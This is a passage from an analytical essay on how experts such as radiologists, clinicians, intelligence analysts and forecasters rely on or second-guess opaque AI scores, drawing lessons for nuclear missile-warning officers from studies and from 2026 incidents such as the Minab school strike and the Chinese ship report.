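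Some participants felt that the simulation's AI "gave us confidence", while others complained that they did not know "what it was optimising for". Pogrebna and Paul conclude that people accepted the AI's output when it agreed with their views and dismissed it when it did not. They give no count of how often this happened, and the organisers had invited everyone to look for bias. Still, this pattern would explain how opacity could produce both deference and distrust, because an officer who already expects an attack can accept a high score without examining it, while one who does not can dismiss the same score as a computer error.

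### Radiologists who counted the same evidence twice

The most precise evidence on how experts use an opaque score comes from *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), in which 227 professional radiologists judged chest X-rays from past patients. For each case, a radiologist saw the X-ray alone, or with the patient's clinical history, an AI's probability for each possible disease, or both. Most of these diseases have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy against the combined judgment of five experienced chest radiologists.

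The AI was more accurate than 78% of the participating radiologists. Seeing the patient's history made the radiologists more accurate on average, but seeing the AI's predictions did not. Their estimates moved towards the predictions, so they had not ignored the AI. They became more accurate when the AI was very confident and less accurate when it was uncertain. The predictions also helped radiologists who were unsure of their own reading and harmed those who were confident.

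Agarwal and colleagues had some radiologists judge the same X-ray with and without the AI, usually at least two weeks apart. From the changes, they estimated how people combined the AI's prediction with their own reading. In simplified form, their model is

log(final odds) = log(odds from own reading) + *b* × log(AI's likelihood ratio)

Someone who gives the AI the right weight has *b* = 1. A value above 1 means too much weight, or automation bias, and a value below 1 means too little, which Agarwal and colleagues call automation neglect.

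The likelihood ratio has to measure what the AI's prediction adds to the radiologist's own reading. Both draw on the same X-ray, so part of the prediction may repeat what the radiologist has already noticed. A radiologist who treats the two as independent counts that part twice. In the model that best fitted the data, radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight and also treated it as independent of their own reading.

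An invented case shows why the two errors have different effects. Suppose a radiologist reads an X-ray and puts the odds of disease at 1 to 2. The AI's prediction would have a likelihood ratio of 6 for someone who had not seen the X-ray, but only 1.5 for this radiologist, because it rests largely on a shadow the radiologist has already noticed.

| How the radiologist uses the AI | Ratio applied | Probability of disease |
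|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 1 | 33% |
| Uses it correctly | 1.5 | 43% |
| Gives it half the right weight | 1.22 | 38% |
| Treats it as independent | 6 | 75% |
| Makes both errors | 2.45 | 55% |

A radiologist whose only error is giving the AI too little weight ends up between the original estimate and the correct one. The decision is then either the one the radiologist would have made alone or the right one, so the AI cannot make it worse. Double counting can push the estimate past the correct one. In this case the evidence still favours "no disease", but a radiologist who makes both errors diagnoses the disease.

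A person can therefore trust a machine too little in general and still give it too much weight when it agrees with them. Warning officers would face the same problem if they looked at a satellite image and then at a score computed from it. Showing the image beside the score does not prevent the error, since the radiologists always had the X-ray in front of them. To avoid it, they would have needed to know how much of the AI's prediction came from features they had already noticed.

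Agarwal and colleagues calculate that most cases should go either to a radiologist without the AI or to the AI alone, unless radiologists learn to combine the two sources properly. Nuclear warning cannot be left to the AI alone as long as governments insist on human judgment. That leaves training officers to combine the score with other evidence, or giving them a display that shows only what the score adds to the evidence already on the screen.

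### Why people defer in one setting and resist in another

People seem to defer to AI advice most readily when they have little ability to judge for themselves. In the aircraft experiment, participants who got every practice round wrong changed their answers after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those with perfect scores. Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* describes a similar difference in an MIT study of medical diagnosis. Non-experts accepted incorrect advice from a language model, while clinicians more often recognised its mistakes.

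Warning officers are experts on their sensors, but nobody has experience recognising a nuclear attack. They may be good at noticing when a classifier mistakes glare for a launch, but no better than beginners at noticing when it mistakes a test for the start of a war. Expertise has limits even in familiar tasks, since the AI made confident radiologists perform worse.

The cadets' results suggest that general education about AI might help, but there is a clearer reason to train officers in the task itself. An officer who practises reading tracks can form an independent opinion to compare with the score. Practice with wrong scores would also show officers how the system fails, which Patriot operator training did not cover. To avoid counting the radar data twice, officers would need exercises in which the score sometimes includes it and sometimes does not. None of these studies randomly assigned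 people to such training.

Horowitz and Kahn cite research in which people became more cautious about algorithms as the stakes rose, and other research in which time pressure made them rely on automation more. A nuclear alarm combines extreme stakes with very little time, so these two effects may counteract each other. The stakes in the experiments were low. The Cologne participants could earn at most ten cents per forecast, and the cadets received a small course credit for finishing the survey, regardless of how well they did.

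The prospect of blame could also make an officer either more or less willing to follow the computer. Haubitz and colleagues note that people take advice partly to share responsibility if things go wrong, which would encourage the officer to go along with it. Lushenko points out that leaders who followed a machine's recommendation into a failed war could lose their posts, which would encourage caution. According to research that Kahn and colleagues cite, people blame harmful actions more than equally harmful failures to act. It is not obvious which choice counts as acting in a warning centre, because passing on an alarm is an action, but the rules may treat it as routine and treat stopping the alarm as the officer's personal decision.

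An officer's trust in a system can matter very little when rules dictate how much to rely on it. Kahn and colleagues warn that if procedures direct personnel to rely on an algorithm more than its accuracy justifies, the resulting errors come from the organisation rather than from anyone's automation bias. Strategic Air Command's alerts of June 1980 likewise resulted largely from procedures.

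## Experts working with learned systems

Most people in these experiments used a machine's advice for an hour or so, with little at stake. Doctors have worked with learned systems on real patients for years, and they can examine the scan or the patient as well as the machine's assessment. A warning officer with a sensor display beside a score would be in much the same position.

### Three departments in one hospital

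*To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2022) is based on ten months of observing 40 radiologists at a large American teaching hospital. The researchers watched more than 1,000 diagnoses in three departments, which handled lung cancer, breast cancer and the bone age of children who were growing slowly. Each department had a neural-network tool that had good published results but gave no reasons for its assessments. The radiologists formed their own opinions before opening the tool's results. In all three departments, their opinions differed from the tool's results in most of the cases observed.

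Only the lung radiologists regularly took the tool's results into account. Their tool circled possible cancers on a CT scan, a set of images that show the body in thin slices. When a circle surprised them, they zoomed in, scrolled through the neighbouring slices, changed the contrast and looked up the patient's earlier scans. One radiologist checked three spots that he had not marked himself, then accepted two and rejected the third. Another rejected two circles after seeing that they surrounded bits of bone. Lebovitz and colleagues call this interrogating the AI, although the radiologists were examining the scans, not the tool. They never found out why the tool had circled a spot, but they could judge the spot without knowing.

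The breast radiologists could have done the same, because their tool also marked places on the image. But each saw more than 100 patients a day and spent less than three minutes on a case. They usually glanced at an unexpected mark and dismissed it as a false positive. "It's not worth my time to evaluate it", one said. They also kept to their own opinion when the tool failed to mark an area that worried them.

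The bone-age tool came closest of the three to producing a fused score. It turned an X-ray of a child's hand into a figure such as "11 years 8 months" without showing which bones had affected the result. The radiologists made their own estimates by comparing the X-ray with a textbook of standard images one year apart, so they could not check a figure given to the month. When they disagreed with the tool, they looked at the same X-ray and textbook again and rarely changed their minds. The developers' method could also produce a map of the parts of the X-ray that had affected the result, but the hospital's version did not include it.

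All three tools were about equally opaque, so opacity alone cannot explain why one department used its tool and the others did not. Lebovitz and colleagues suggest that use depended on how much the tool reduced the radiologists' uncertainty, how much time they had and how much other evidence they could examine. For example, a radiologist can check hundreds of views in a CT scan but only one in a hand X-ray. The tools may also have differed in accuracy, which the researchers could not measure.

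The bone-age radiologists mostly ignored the computer's figure even though they could not check it. This counts against the idea that people accept computer output they cannot check. However, the radiologists had already formed an opinion from the X-ray, whereas an officer who saw only a fused score would have none to rely on.

Using the tools took extra time in all three departments, even for simple cases, although Lebovitz and colleagues do not say how much. The lung radiologists thought the extra time was worthwhile, and some came to depend on the tool. When it failed to load one afternoon, a radiologist messaged and then telephoned the technician, worked on another case while she waited, and only reluctantly finished the diagnosis without it. A warning crew used to having a score might hesitate in the same way if it disappeared during an alarm.

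Nobody knows whether the radiologists who ignored their tools were right, because the hospital lacked full information on patients' later outcomes. In one case, a breast radiologist called a patient back because of a spot that the tool had not marked. A colleague looked at the new images a week later and judged the spot harmless. The tool may have been right and the second appointment unnecessary.

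### A sepsis alert that doctors could check at the bedside

In sepsis, the body's reaction to an infection damages its own organs, and delayed treatment can be fatal. TREWS, a learned system, monitors patients' records and alerts staff when the risk of sepsis looks high. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) is based on interviews with 13 doctors and seven nurses who had used TREWS for at least six months at one American hospital.

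TREWS had replaced a simple rule-based alert that went off when a patient met a short list of criteria. All the clinicians preferred TREWS, although none of them fully understood it and some wrongly thought that it, like the old alert, just compared measurements with fixed thresholds. They remembered the old alert as often wrong, and as repeating after a doctor had ruled out sepsis. Although anyone could read the old rule, they trusted TREWS more because it was more reliable.

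TREWS did offer an explanation on its page, which listed the patient's measurements and put a star beside the most important ones. To choose them, the software replaced each measurement with the average for all patients and calculated how much the risk changed. The clinicians had little time to study such explanations and did not think that knowing the model's logic in a particular case would change their decision. They went to see the patient instead, since, as one emergency doctor said, the system "can't help you with what it can't see".

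After hearing from clinicians, the developers had made that check easier by programming TREWS to hold back its alert until the patient showed some sign of organ trouble. An earlier alert might have saved time, but doctors would have found nothing at the bedside to confirm it and might have stopped trusting the system. Missile warning involves the same trade-off on a much shorter timescale. Holding back a satellite alarm until radar could detect the missile would give officers a second source to check, but would leave them much less time to do so.

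Over two years at five hospitals, TREWS raised 31,591 alerts. Clinicians recorded an evaluation for 89% of them and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those evaluated, which leaves roughly 10,700 alerts confirmed and 17,400 evaluated but not confirmed. Henry and colleagues report that users of most other alert systems respond to only 6–45% of alerts unless the hospital has dedicated staff for it. Clinicians evaluated most TREWS alerts but confirmed fewer than half of those, which fits neither wholesale deference to the system nor wholesale distrust of it.

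The figures do not include how many of those decisions were right, which a measure of second-guessing would need. They also describe a slower kind of work, because clinicians had evaluated only 53% of the alerts after an hour. In the interviews, people described their own habits to a research team that included some of the system's developers, at a hospital where the system was popular.

### Breast screening in Sweden

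A team can get better results from a learned system without fully knowing how it reaches its outputs. The best evidence is a Swedish randomised trial of about 106,000 women, which Gommers and colleagues (2026) report in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. In one group, software gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists would read it. The software also marked suspicious areas for them. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI. Screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, with no increase in false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant.

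The trial tested the radiologists and software together and did not measure second-guessing. The radiologists could have reached 80.5% by accepting nearly everything the software marked or by carefully rejecting its mistakes. To tell these apart, the researchers would have had to count the software's wrong marks and how many of them the radiologists rejected.

Still, the American breast department used its tool differently, to give a further opinion on every case to people who had no time for it. In Sweden, the software's score also determined which cases got a second reader, and it did not have to convince anybody for that purpose. The tools and the health systems differed too, so the division of labour may not explain the difference. The physician Eric Topol and the AI researcher Pranav Rajpurkar have proposed a similar division for radiology in general. In RSNA's *Researchers Advocate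 for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025), Rajpurkar describes the field as "stuck between distrust and dependence", and the two call for a clear separation between the machine's work and the radiologist's.

A warning centre could use a classifier in this way, to decide how many analysts examine a track rather than to tell them what the track is. The analysts would judge the sensor data for themselves. But a real missile with a low score would get the least attention.

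### The Chinese ship

Intelligence analysts can often read the data behind a machine's answer too. In spring 2026, during the American and Israeli war against Iran, a report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. American forces prepared to intercept the ship, but called off the operation when officials determined that a chatbot used by an analyst had misidentified the cargo (*Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship*, The Straits Times, 2026). Lillis and Cohen revealed the error for CNN in September (*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, 2026). One of CNN's anonymous sources said the report had "almost started a war".

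The analyst worked for Special Operations Command Pacific and had asked the chatbot to analyse the ship's cargo manifest, according to Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026). Nobody has suggested that the manifest was false, so on the published evidence the chatbot drew a wrong conclusion from usable data.

Opacity's role is harder to determine. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, points out that CNN's story does not explain exactly how the analyst used the AI or how anyone discovered the error. CNN also did not specify what the ship was really carrying. Keating thinks the incident looks like a textbook case of automation bias. It may be one, but only if the analyst relied on the chatbot instead of checking the manifest. The analyst may have read the manifest but not known enough about nuclear equipment to spot the mistake,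 in which case more time with the raw data would not have helped.

The people who received the report were probably in a weaker position to question it than the analyst, because they had a finished conclusion and perhaps no sign that a chatbot had produced it. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who now studies wargames at Stanford, told Keating that bad analysts have always neglected to question where their data came from. She said AI makes it easier for them to be confident with "so much less visibility into where the data is coming from". The "F-14" label on the Vincennes's large screens also didn't show where it came from, even though a crew member had typed it in by hand.

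People eventually rejected the machine's answer, but military aircraft were already in the air by then. The report had circulated long enough for American forces to plan an operation.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, an American strike hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. It killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to Agahi. American forces were using Palantir's Maven Smart System to help choose targets. According to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Foreign Policy In Focus, 2026), Maven analyses data from satellites, drones, radars and intelligence reports to identify potential targets, and it supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in Iran.

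Outdated data is the best-supported explanation for the mistake. Chennamkulath (2026) writes in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* that the site had changed, but the military's intelligence record of it had not been adequately updated. Keating also considers this the likely cause. If so, the data were wrong before any model used them, as with the misaligned Iranian radar in 2020, and an explanation of the model's reasoning would not have exposed the error. It would have been more useful to show when somebody had last confirmed what the buildings were for.

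The AI's role is much less certain. Four months after the strike, the Associated Press reported that the full story was still unknown (Frankel, *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago*, 2026). According to a partisan newsletter's summary (Erfan, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, 2026), a Bloomberg investigation in September cited officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review who blamed overreliance on AI as well as outdated satellite images and staff cuts. These accounts leave open whether Maven proposed the school as a target or passed on an entry from an older list, and what the people who approved the strike saw on their screens.

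Citing CNN, PressTV's *US ignored intelligence warnings before triple-tap strike on Minab school* (2026) reports that senior commanders bypassed database warnings that their information on targets was out of date. The claim is unconfirmed, and PressTV is Iranian state media, so it speaks for a party to the war. If the claim is true, the commanders had a visible reason for doubt and went ahead anyway, and a more transparent model would not have stopped them.

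The pace of the campaign may have left people little time to question the systems' output. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. People could have had longer than that to check each target, since fifty teams working in parallel would have had over an hour for each, and planners could have prepared many of the targets before the war. Even so, former officials told O'Connor that the systems had largely worked as programmed and that the people using them might be unable to keep up. One of them, Steven Feldstein, said that the military was using such systems mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible. Missile-warning software like Northrop Grumman's is meant instead to give people fewer things to examine.

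After the strike, Palantir changed Maven so that it reviews the underlying intelligence again before making a recommendation, as Keating reports from Bloomberg. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, also tightened its targeting procedures and made more use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*. These changes address old data, which seems to be the right problem, but rechecking the same record would only turn up the same description. The review can catch an error like the one at Minab only if it uses newer information, such as a recent satellite image, or at least flags records that nobody has confirmed for years.

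The changes also have the software do part of the second-guessing. This could prevent many mistakes, since software can recheck thousands of records without fatigue. It could also lead people to check less themselves, as the students in Manzey's experiments did when their alarms were usually right. The remaining errors would then be those that both the software and its own review had missed.

### Time, feedback and real events

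Doctors and intelligence analysts differ from warning officers in how long they have to check each case, how they find out whether they were right and how often the threat or illness is real. Two other groups do work closer to missile warning. Tornado forecasters watch Doppler radar, which measures how fast rain and debris are moving towards or away from it, and some also see a machine-learning model's estimate of the chance of a tornado. Analysts who monitor the nuclear test ban check automatic detections of earthquakes and explosions against the waveforms, the recorded vibrations of the ground.

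| Work | Time to check a case | How experts learn whether they were right | How common real events are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast screening | Under three minutes at the American hospital | Further tests, or cancers that appear later | A few cancers per 1,000 women screened |
| Sepsis alerts | Often more than an hour | The patient's condition over the next hours and days | 38% of evaluated TREWS alerts |
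| Tornado warning | Minutes | Sightings and damage, usually within a day or so | Many tornadoes a year |
| Test-ban monitoring | Hours or days | Data from other stations and later analysis | Earthquakes every day, nuclear tests very rarely |
| Nuclear warning | Minutes | Quickly for test firings and space launches, never yet for an attack | No nuclear missile attack so far |

Of these experts, tornado forecasters have the time limits closest to those of warning officers. They can look for rotation on the radar, compare it with the computed probability and soon find out which was the better guide. Over a few seasons, a forecaster can learn which kinds of storm the model gets wrong. The clinicians who used TREWS likewise said they came to understand the system by watching how it behaved with different patients. Warning officers can learn this way only from glare and ordinary launches.

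Test-ban analysts are closer to warning officers, since both rarely see the event they are meant to detect. Analysts get daily practice at correcting the software on earthquakes and mine blasts, but may go years without seeing a nuclear test. Unlike warning officers, they can take their time, ask for more data and revise a wrong conclusion.

Time is also short for different reasons. The breast radiologists dismissed their tool's marks because another hundred patients were waiting, and a hospital could relieve that pressure by hiring more staff. A warning centre can put its whole crew on a single serious alarm, but adding staff would not give it more time before the missile arrives. Three minutes might be enough for a crew to check one circle on one image, but probably not to do what the lung radiologists did, going back and forth through the scan and looking up old images until the machine's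 answer made sense or clearly did not.
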